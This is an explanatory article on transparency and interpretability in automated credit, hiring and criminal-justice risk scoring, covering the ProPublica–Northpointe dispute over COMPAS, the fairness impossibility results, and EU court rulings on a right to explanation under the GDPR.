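# Transparency in automated high-stakes decisions and the case for interpretable models

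## What black box and interpretable models are, and where they decide about people

Transparency in automated decision-making is the extent to which people can find out that a computer model helped decide something about them, why it gave its result, and how it works in general. It matters most for high-stakes decisions, which strongly affect a person's life, such as those on credit, hiring, bail, sentencing or public benefits. Many of the models that lenders, employers and courts use for these decisions are black boxes, which people cannot follow because the model is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Some researchers want to replace them with interpretable models, built in a form that people can read and check directly, such as a short rule list or a points table. The main dispute in the field is whether interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes, and whether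 they serve people better when they do.

### A loan, a job, a release from jail

A credit score predicts credit behavior, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time, according to *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It is calculated from information in the person's credit reports, including bill payments, current debts, the age and number of accounts, the share of available credit in use, and recent applications. Scores usually range from 300 to 850, and higher is better. FICO, the company behind the most widely used scores, reports that 90 percent of the top US lenders use them. Lenders use the score to decide whether to lend, at what interest rate and up to what limit. Each lender sets its own cutoff, as the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) explains. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review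 by the US Government Accountability Office, describes models that go beyond credit reports and use rent and utility payments to assess people without a credit score.

In hiring, the data are mostly text. Eightfold sells software that Microsoft, PayPal and others use to vet applicants. According to Eightfold (2025), its model takes a résumé or application and the employer's job description and gives a match score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, so the same person gets different scores for different jobs. A recruiter can see the candidates in ranked order, view a short breakdown of each score (skills, past work, job titles), and hire anyone regardless of rank. That freedom may matter less when several hundred people apply and the recruiter starts at the top of the list. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports that employers use the score mainly in the first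 phase of outside applications. The audit covered more than 29 million assessments from 2024 and 2025, counting only those where candidates had declared demographic details.

After an arrest, a judge must decide whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. Many US courts give the judge a risk score from a tool such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, describes the procedure. The PSA uses nine facts: the person's age, whether the current offense is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six items of past record, such as felony convictions and missed court dates. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A locally written table then matches scores to release conditions. In an example from the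 same organization, scores of 1 and 2 lead to release on a promise to return, while scores of 5 and 6 lead to release with pretrial services. The judge weighs the resulting recommendation along with other information and can depart from it.

So the recruiter and the judge still make the final decision, at least formally, but a lender does not have to. US lending rules (*§ 202.2 Definitions*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) define a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" and determines, alone or together with other information, whether an applicant counts as creditworthy.

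### How developers fit a model to past cases

Developers of these models seldom choose the weights by hand. The Federal Reserve report describes the usual procedure for credit. The developer collects a large sample of past accounts for which the outcome is already known, and sorts them into "goods" (repaid as agreed) and "bads" (defaulted). A traditional rule of thumb asks for at least 1,500 bads. Next the developer turns each credit record into a set of characteristics, often by cutting a number into ranges: use of available credit above 90 percent, between 50 and 90, below 50. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best tie those characteristics to what happened later. The standard choice is logistic regression, which for a probability of default *p* has the form

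log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

where each *x* is a characteristic and each *b* is its fitted weight. Rescale the weights and they become points that anyone holding the table could add up. A typical credit model has eight to fifteen characteristics. Finally the developer tests the model on a "hold-out" sample, cases kept aside during the fitting, because a model can match the cases that shaped it and still do badly on new ones.

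The other scores are built the same way. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that the PSA's original developers worked from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Eightfold trained its model on hiring data. More complex methods are also built this way but aren't limited to a simple sum, so thousands of small interactions among the inputs can affect the result.

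A model can only predict the outcomes in its records, and some of those outcomes depend partly on other people's decisions. An arrest depends partly on what the police did, whereas a loan default is something the borrower did. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2025) tested Eightfold's model on data that counted a candidate as a success if the employer went as far as, for example, an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. A high score on that measure predicts that employers will like a candidate, which doesn't establish that the candidate would do the job well.

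### Two kinds of black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two meanings of "black box": a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend", and a function that is proprietary.

Complexity alone can make a system a black box, as with Gem's hiring tool, AI Ranking. The recruiter sets the criteria, and a large language model scores each résumé against them from 0 to 100 percent, according to BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024). But nobody can trace how the model got from the words of the résumé to the score. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued with other US agencies, warned that the workings of some automated systems are unclear even to their developers.

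Secrecy has the same effect on a formula that would fit on one page. FICO publishes the five groups of inputs behind its scores and their rough importance (payment history 35 percent, amounts owed 30, length of history 15, new credit and credit mix 10 each), but this is not enough to compute anyone's score. Less is public about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A comparison by the R Street Institute (2023) could list only broad categories for it, such as family and living situation, because the company does not disclose the specifics. Yet Rudin concludes from its documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if it were not secret.

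Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points used to calculate PSA scores. For the new-arrest score, a pending charge adds 3 points, an earlier sentence to incarceration adds 2, and a prior felony conviction adds 1. The points are published, so a defense lawyer with the client's record can recalculate the total.

An owner can open a secret formula by publishing it, but publishing the billions of numbers inside a language model would not help most readers understand it. Interpretability is a matter of degree, and Rudin doubts that one definition could suit every field. For structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a plain meaning such as age or income, a common measure is how few parts the model has, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

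### One refused loan, two lenders

An invented applicant makes the difference concrete. Dana earns $45,000 a year, owes $16,500, missed one payment in the past twelve months and has held her job for three years. The first lender uses an interpretable model, and this is all of it:

| Fact about the applicant | Risk points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past 12 months | 2 |
| Owes more than a third of a year's income | 2 |
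| Has held the current job for less than a year | 1 |

The lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more, and Dana has 4. The table is the reason for the refusal, so nobody needs a separate explanation. She can check that the lender has her debts right. She can also work out that paying off $1,500 would bring her debt down to exactly a third of her income, leave her with 2 points and get her the loan. A statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the decision is called a counterfactual explanation.

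The second lender uses a black box that combines 400 inputs, including two years of bank transactions, through thousands of small decision trees. It puts Dana's chance of default at 30 percent, and the lender refuses anyone above 20 percent. The staff cannot say why she got 30 percent, so they use an after-the-fact explanation, which is an account of the output produced by a separate method once the model exists. Here the method fits a simple formula that approximately reproduces the black box's scores for past applicants. For Dana, the formula starts at the average applicant's 12 percent, adds 11 points for her debts and 9 for the missed payment, and subtracts 2 for her steady job, to get 30 percent. An explanation that assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to the score in this way is called a feature attribution.

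It reads much like the first lender's table. But suppose the black box makes almost no use of total debt, and a run of payday-loan repayments in Dana's bank history raised her score. People with heavy debts take payday loans more often, so a formula based on debt can reproduce the scores quite well and still misdescribe how the black box computes them. Dana pays off $1,500 and applies again, but her score barely changes. The explanation was accurate about the output but not faithful, meaning that it didn't describe what the model really computes. Unfaithful explanations can be detected, but only if someone checks. The lender could have caught this error by rerunning the black box with a smaller debt.

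### Counting the mistakes

Comparing models requires measures of how often they are wrong. In a hypothetical example, a model sorts 100 loan applicants into three bands by predicted chance of default. The lender lends to all of them and waits to see who repays.

| Predicted chance of default | Applicants | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 38 |
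| **Total** | **100** | **20** | **80** |

Suppose the lender had refused everyone in the top band. It would have turned away 10 of the 80 people who repaid. This gives a false positive rate of 12.5 percent, which is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model wrongly flags. It would also have accepted 10 of the 20 who defaulted. This gives a false negative rate of 50 percent, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. If the lender had also refused the middle band, the false negative rate would have fallen to 10 percent and the false positive rate would have risen to 52.5 percent. The same model produces both sets of rates, depending on the cut-off that somebody has to choose.

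Accuracy alone does not show any of this, because refusing the top band and lending to everybody both give the right answer for 80 applicants out of 100.

The words "positive" and "negative" cause much confusion. In lending, the positive is usually the bad outcome, default, so a false positive is a reliable person refused a loan. If the positive is a good candidate for a job, then a good candidate who is rejected is a false negative. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives this warning along with the standard definitions.

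Scores are calibrated when they match how often the outcome occurs. In the table, 50 percent of the people scored at 50 percent defaulted, as did 20 percent of those scored at 20 percent and 5 percent of those scored at 5 percent. In disputes about fairness, calibration also requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever group they belong to. If the top band held ten men and ten women, about five of each should default. In the PSA example from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, people with a failure-to-appear score of 1 have an 89 percent success rate. Calibration across groups would require about the same rate for Black and white defendants with that score, though a judge still could not be certain whether a particular defendant would appear.

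AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's 20 defaulters and 80 repayers form 1,600 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter has the higher score in 1,004 pairs, and the two tie in 432. Counting each tie as half gives 1,220 out of 1,600, an AUC of 0.76. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work at Eightfold, reported an AUC of 0.85 for the company's own model and 0.77 for the best of the general-purpose language models they tried in 2025. AUC does not depend on any cut-off, so it is useful for comparing models but does not show how many people a particular lender wrongly refuses.

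### What "transparency" can mean

People who call for transparency may want any of three things, and an organization can supply one without the others.

The most basic form of transparency is notice, which means telling people that a system is in use. ADP (2026), which sells recruiting software, lets applicants opt out of its automated résumé score for a given job, and recruiters still see their applications. Applicants can opt out only if they know the score exists. In January 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026) described a class action against Eightfold by applicants who allege that the company compiled reports on them that they could not see or correct. Eightfold denies the claims.

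Asking for the reasons behind one decision is a different request. A US lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice stating its reasons. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires courts that use the PSA to include the person's result on each of the nine factors, and all three scores, in every assessment report. Dana could get reasons from either of her lenders, but only the first could be sure they were accurate without further checks.

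Inspection, the most extensive kind of transparency, means giving outsiders access to the whole model so they can test it on their own cases and argue about whether a given factor belongs in it. The PSA allows this, but COMPAS does not. GAO defines "explainability" as the ability to understand how and why a system produces its decisions. Financial regulators who use the term may mean either reasons or inspection, so it helps to ask which.

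None of the three guarantees a fair result. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told Kulp that even if the applicants win, the 55-year-old statute they rely on would bring only limited transparency, "likely not enough to ensure the fairness of these systems."

### Four views on what to do

Rudin and like-minded researchers want high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models wherever one predicts as well as the black box, which they expect to be nearly always. Defenders of complex models want to keep them for their capabilities and add explanations afterward, so that people like Dana get reasons they can act on. Others would judge any model, interpretable or not, by testing how often it errs, about whom, and whether decisions improve when people use it. Some critics oppose using prediction for these decisions at all, because they think a forecast is the wrong basis for jailing or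 refusing a person, however accurate or easy to read the model is.

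## The ProPublica investigation of COMPAS and the dispute over it

COMPAS is a secret tool, though Rudin believes people could read it if its owner published it. It became the best-known case in this field in May 2016, when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The company behind it denied this. Within a year, researchers had proved that both sides' figures could be correct at once. The dispute then turned to what the formula computes, which outsiders could not look up.

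### A questionnaire and a hidden formula

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe (now equivant) in 1989 and developed COMPAS there. Staff fill in answers to 137 questions from criminal records or by asking the defendant. Some questions concern past offenses. Others ask whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the person agrees that "A hungry person has a right to steal." None of the questions asks about race. The software turns the answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new offense and one for the risk of a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

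Northpointe has published its equation for the violence score without the values of the weights. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces the equation from the company's guide for practitioners. The equation is a weighted sum of five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work and education. The guide writes every weight as the letter *w*.

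Most of the 137 answers are used instead to identify needs such as drug treatment. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a study by Dressel and Farid, states that the risk assessment has "six inputs only." But one input can combine many answers, and the violence score uses up to 26 of the questions.

Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS scores in 2008 to reduce jail crowding by helping judges decide whom to release before trial. Judges in other places saw the scores at sentencing. In Wisconsin in 2013, a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools had a plea deal for a year in county jail. After looking at his scores, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Brennan testified on appeal that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given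 without the scores.

### How ProPublica tested the scores

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how the reporters used Florida's strong open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and searched for each one by name and date of birth in the county's criminal records up to April 1, 2016. They checked 400 of the matches by hand and found that 3.75 percent were wrong.

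A person counted as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period Northpointe used. Traffic tickets and missed court dates did not count. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. After the reporters dropped people without enough follow-up, 7,214 remained.

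Of the people whom COMPAS flagged as likely to commit any new offense, 61 percent did. *Machine Bias* also presents this figure as the tool's overall accuracy, but COMPAS classified 65 percent of all 7,214 people correctly. Of the people it flagged for violence, 20 percent went on to commit a violent offense. That rate is low partly because violent reoffending was rare. Only 8 percent of the people with a low violence score committed a violent offense, so a flag did carry some information.

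The errors fell differently on Black and white defendants:

| Any new offense within two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 | 461 |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |

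A Black defendant who did not reoffend was thus almost twice as likely to have a medium or high score as a white defendant who did not. The gap remained when the reporters raised the cutoff and counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, with false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to see whether criminal history or age could explain the difference in scores. Among people of the same sex and age band, with similar records and the same later behavior, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score for general reoffending and 77 percent more likely to get one for violent reoffending.

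### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe analyzed the same data, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It mainly argued that a score meant the same thing regardless of the defendant's race. Of defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. The scores also ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers, likewise concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had not shown bias. They argued that calibration was the proper test and that COMPAS passed it.

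ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same errors but divided them by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants. ProPublica divided them by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and got 45 percent. Northpointe divided them by the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS had flagged, which gives 37 percent. For white defendants, 349 wrong flags come to 23 percent by the first method and 41 percent by the second. ProPublica's figure matters to a defendant who knows he will not reoffend, since it is his chance of being wrongly flagged, while Northpointe's matters to a judge looking at a defendant who has been flagged.

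### Why both sets of figures could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool which satisfies Northpointe's test will usually fail ProPublica's. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, it is always true that

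FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. A hypothetical tool assesses 10,000 people from each group, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent for both groups.

| | 51% reoffend | 39% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 5,100 | 3,900 |
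| Those the tool flags (65% of them) | 3,315 | 2,535 |
| Everyone the tool flags, if 60% of them reoffend | 5,525 | 4,225 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 2,210 | 1,690 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 4,900 | 6,100 |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **28%** |

The first group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people in it. A fixed 40 percent of those flags are mistakes, and these mistakes are spread over fewer people who do not reoffend. The calculation uses no information about race or how the tool works.

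The developer could close the gap in false positive rates only by making the groups differ on another measure. Suppose the false positive rate is 28 percent in both groups. If a flag must still mean a 60 percent chance of reoffending in both, the tool will miss 60 percent of the reoffenders in the first group and 35 percent in the second. If it must miss 35 percent in both, a flag will mean a 71 percent chance of reoffending in the first group and a 60 percent chance in the second. Judges would then have reason to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

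Chouldechova's result concerns a single cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, read as probabilities. They set three conditions: the scores must be calibrated within each group, people who do not reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and people who do reoffend must also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

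A short piece of algebra shows why. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who reoffend. Write *x* for the average score of those who reoffend and *y* for the average score of those who do not. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to

(1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *y* = 0 and *x* = 1. In that case, everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has 0. Kleinberg and his coauthors also showed that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal reoffending rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result applies to risk estimates from any source, including human judges.

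These proofs show that a gap in error rates does not by itself mean a tool is defective, but the gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova calculated the effect of giving flagged people a heavier penalty. If everyone with a medium or high score got an extra year in jail, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who were not going to reoffend, because 45 percent of the Black defendants were flagged compared with 23 percent of the white defendants. This assumes judges follow the scores, but the Broward judge who handled most pretrial hearings told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

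The reoffending rates can also be challenged because they count arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, policing explains some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent and also affects the error rates calculated from those figures.

### Two corrections to ProPublica's work

ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) became the first to publicly identify a serious mistake in it, by plotting when defendants took the COMPAS questionnaire. The criminal records ended around April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed these people only if they did not reoffend, which left 998 extra reoffenders in the data. Without them, the reoffending rate falls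 from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent.

The correction barely changes the error rates by race. The false positive rate stays the same because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein removed none of them. The false negative rate moves from 28.0 to 27.9 percent for Black defendants and from 47.7 to 48.8 percent for white defendants, because the 998 people removed had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. The share of flagged people who reoffended, ProPublica's headline figure, falls from 61 to 52 percent. Northpointe had relied on the same faulty data, and the correction slightly weakens its case. Among flagged defendants, 55 percent of Black defendants and 49 percent of white defendants reoffended, a gap of six points, compared with four in the original data. The overall reoffending rates are now 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white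 defendants, still far enough apart for Chouldechova's formula to imply a difference in error rates.

Rudin, Wang and Coker challenged the other half of ProPublica's case, the regression on race. They tried to work out part of the hidden COMPAS formula from the scores it produced. According to Northpointe's guide, a person's score falls in a straight line with age. To test this, they looked at people with no known criminal history whose current arrest was their first. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so their scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, the scores drop steeply through the twenties and more slowly after that.

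They then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and used several machine learning methods to predict the remainder, with and without the person's race as an input. Including race barely improved the predictions, reducing the best method's typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also concluded that ProPublica's regression had shown only that a formula using race can approximate COMPAS, although a formula without race can do so almost as well.

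Their description of ProPublica's regression is not quite accurate. They write that it assumed a straight-line effect of age, but the published results sort defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the middle band, although the reconstructed curve gives a clearly higher score at 27 than at 33. With bands this wide, the regression could still easily have attributed to race some of the effect of age.

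Rudin and her coauthors acknowledge that their reconstruction also has gaps. They had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, and they could not explain much of the score after removing age. A proxy for race may enter the score through those missing answers, such as the one about how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage.

They also argued that the error rates prove nothing, since a rule based only on age produces a gap too. If a court flagged everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else, the false positive rate in Broward County would be about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, because they were younger on average. A published model with three short rules about age, sex and past offenses has a gap as wide as COMPAS's. These results make it harder to infer a hidden racial factor from unequal errors, but they don't answer objections to unequal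 errors whatever their cause. They also mean that replacing COMPAS with an interpretable model would not have removed the unequal errors.

### What secrecy cost people with scores

In 2016, a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. Rebecca Wexler told his story the following year in a *New York Times* article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part. Rodríguez found that one of the answers in his assessment was wrong, but he went back before the board in 2017 with the same faulty score. He could point to the mistake, but he could not show whether, or by how much, it had raised his score, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret.

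Mistakes of this kind are probably common. Suppose each of 130 answers has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. The chance that a questionnaire contains at least one error is then

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

or 73 percent. Rudin, Wang and Coker go further and suggest that a 1 percent error rate could put several mistakes on almost every questionnaire, which is too strong: the chance of two or more is about 37 percent. Many of the mistakes would also be in answers that never reach the risk score. For the 26 questions behind the violence score, the chance of at least one error is 23 percent, and for the nine factors in the PSA it is 9 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate for COMPAS.

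Some scores in the Broward data look wrong. One man with 28 prior charges, including 11 for robbery with a deadly weapon, received the lowest possible violence score. Rudin and her coauthors suspect that someone entered his record incorrectly or left it out. They cannot confirm this, because without the weights an outsider cannot distinguish a typing mistake from a correct but surprising score.

A published formula can still be given wrong data. In San Francisco, staff using a much simpler tool entered too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial. Openness makes such an error easier to find and its effect easier to prove, if someone checks the data in time.

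Secrecy also makes a correct score harder to use. The COMPAS risk scores leave out the current charge, so a man in the Broward data who was charged with kidnapping but had no earlier offenses scored 1. A judge who assumes that the score includes the charge may find the 1 reassuring and not consider the charge separately. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) makes the more general point that judges cannot sensibly adjust a score for new facts, such as a drug treatment program, without knowing how much the old facts counted.

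Northpointe replied that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. If so, the government that holds the defendant can see the formula, but the defendant, the defense lawyer and independent researchers cannot. As for the bent age line, the company said its guide was an informal description for practitioners and was never meant as a technical document. The 2020 article disputes that the description is informal, because it is an equation.

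### A dispute about race and a dispute about secrecy

The public argument over COMPAS was mostly about race. Angwin and colleagues also reported that Northpointe would not disclose its calculations, and that defendants could not see what was driving the disparity. Rudin and her coauthors wrote in 2020 that much of the literature on algorithmic fairness grew out of *Machine Bias*, but that almost none of it considered whether people could see or understand the model. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) rejects ProPublica's findings on race but still counts COMPAS as a warning, because secret commercial scores may violate defendants' rights to due process, make wrong inputs hard to catch, and come with no independent guarantee of fairness or performance.

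Whether COMPAS penalizes people for things closely tied to race remained unsettled because its weights were secret. If the weights had been public, people could have seen how many points a missing job or a jailed parent adds, without a regression or a reconstruction, and argued about whether it should. Disclosure would not have settled the dispute over false positive rates. The difference in those rates follows from the difference in reoffending rates, and deciding whether to equalize error rates or to make a score mean the same thing for each group is a choice about values.

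Barenstein found ProPublica's mistake, and Rudin and her coauthors could dispute its regression, because the reporters had released their data and code. This is evidence for openness, since nobody could examine Northpointe's formula in the same way. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores in *State v. Loomis* in 2016.

### COMPAS today

COMPAS is still in use, and its weights are still secret. In 2020 Rudin and her coauthors understood that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. But Severson (2026) still describes the weights as proprietary in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report from January. Severson says hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, but cites sources from 2009 and 2019, so the current number may be different.

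In 2023, New York's parole board was using a version called COMPAS Re-entry. Fordham Law News (2023) reported on an article by the law professor Martha Rayner that criticized its lack of transparency. Prisoners sometimes want the board to take their scores into account. In a 2021 case, a man who had been denied parole appealed on the ground that the board had ignored his COMPAS result or departed from it, and the appeals unit threw out the denial (New York State Board of Parole, *Administrative Appeal Decision*, 2021). According to San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability*, the Vera Institute of Justice read 168 hearing transcripts in 2023 and found that most of the people denied parole had low COMPAS scores.

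The New Mexico jail that Severson studied uses COMPAS to decide how securely to house people held beyond the first few days. Staff override its recommendation in about 5 percent of cases. Courts in the same county use the PSA, so a person arrested there can receive both a PSA score, whose point values are published, and a COMPAS score, whose weights are secret.

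## What European law requires

Northpointe could withhold the weights of COMPAS from defendants as a trade secret. In the European Union, companies can no longer use secrecy as a blanket defense. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people rights against decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that these rights include a right to an explanation. Newer laws on consumer credit and artificial intelligence also cover some decisions that a person makes with a computer's help.

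### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

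Article 15(1)(h) lets people find out whether they have faced a decision of this kind. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive, so a European counterpart of COMPAS would mostly fall outside these two articles.

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, one of the introductory passages that give the reasons for the regulation but are not binding on their own. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that companies did not have to explain individual decisions. Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about logic for the notice that a company gives when it obtains the data, usually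 before any decision has been made. The three argued that the phrase could therefore promise only a general description of the system, and that it had to mean the same in Article 15. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out.

Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps the person who receives it, for instance to contest the decision. They also doubted that describing a system was very different from explaining its decision, because a model computes its output from the inputs by fixed steps, and anyone who knows the steps and the inputs can work out why it gave that output. Dana, the invented loan applicant, could do this with the first lender's three-line table. The argument holds only in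 principle for the second lender's thousands of trees, because she could not follow the steps even if she had them all.

### When a score is itself the decision

The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to let companies avoid the rule easily. A credit agency could claim that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank could say that an employee had signed the refusal and that it did not know how the agency had calculated the number.

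On 7 December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had supplied a score for a loan applicant whom the lender then refused. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

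How much a person must rely on an automated output for Article 22 to apply will depend on the facts. Article 22 probably doesn't cover a recruiter who reads every application and often departs from the automated ranking. If the recruiter opens only the top twenty of several hundred applications, the ranking may well count as the decision for the other applicants.

### A ten-euro phone contract

After SCHUFA settled who makes the decision, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what the company must then explain. A mobile phone company had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to give her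 meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing further, and the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. CK had to sue again to have the ruling enforced.

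The Vienna Administrative Court then appointed an expert to help determine exactly what information the agency had to give CK. The expert said the agency should disclose information that included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

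The information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her not creditworthy, even for €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account was untrue, and observed that the right of access would be useless if companies could satisfy it with incorrect information. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

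### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so Article 15(1)(h) must give them enough information to use their rights under Article 22. In paragraph 57 the judges relied on recital 71, which Wachter and her coauthors had set aside as non-binding, and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it gave for the person concerned. Selbst and Powles had earlier read the regulation the same way on this point.

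The company must explain, briefly and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58). Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The company need not always disclose the full algorithm (paragraph 60), but the complexity of the calculation does not excuse it from explaining (paragraph 61).

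Paragraph 61 also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release does not bind the Court, and the addition probably changes little, because a description of the procedure could hardly leave out what it did with the data.

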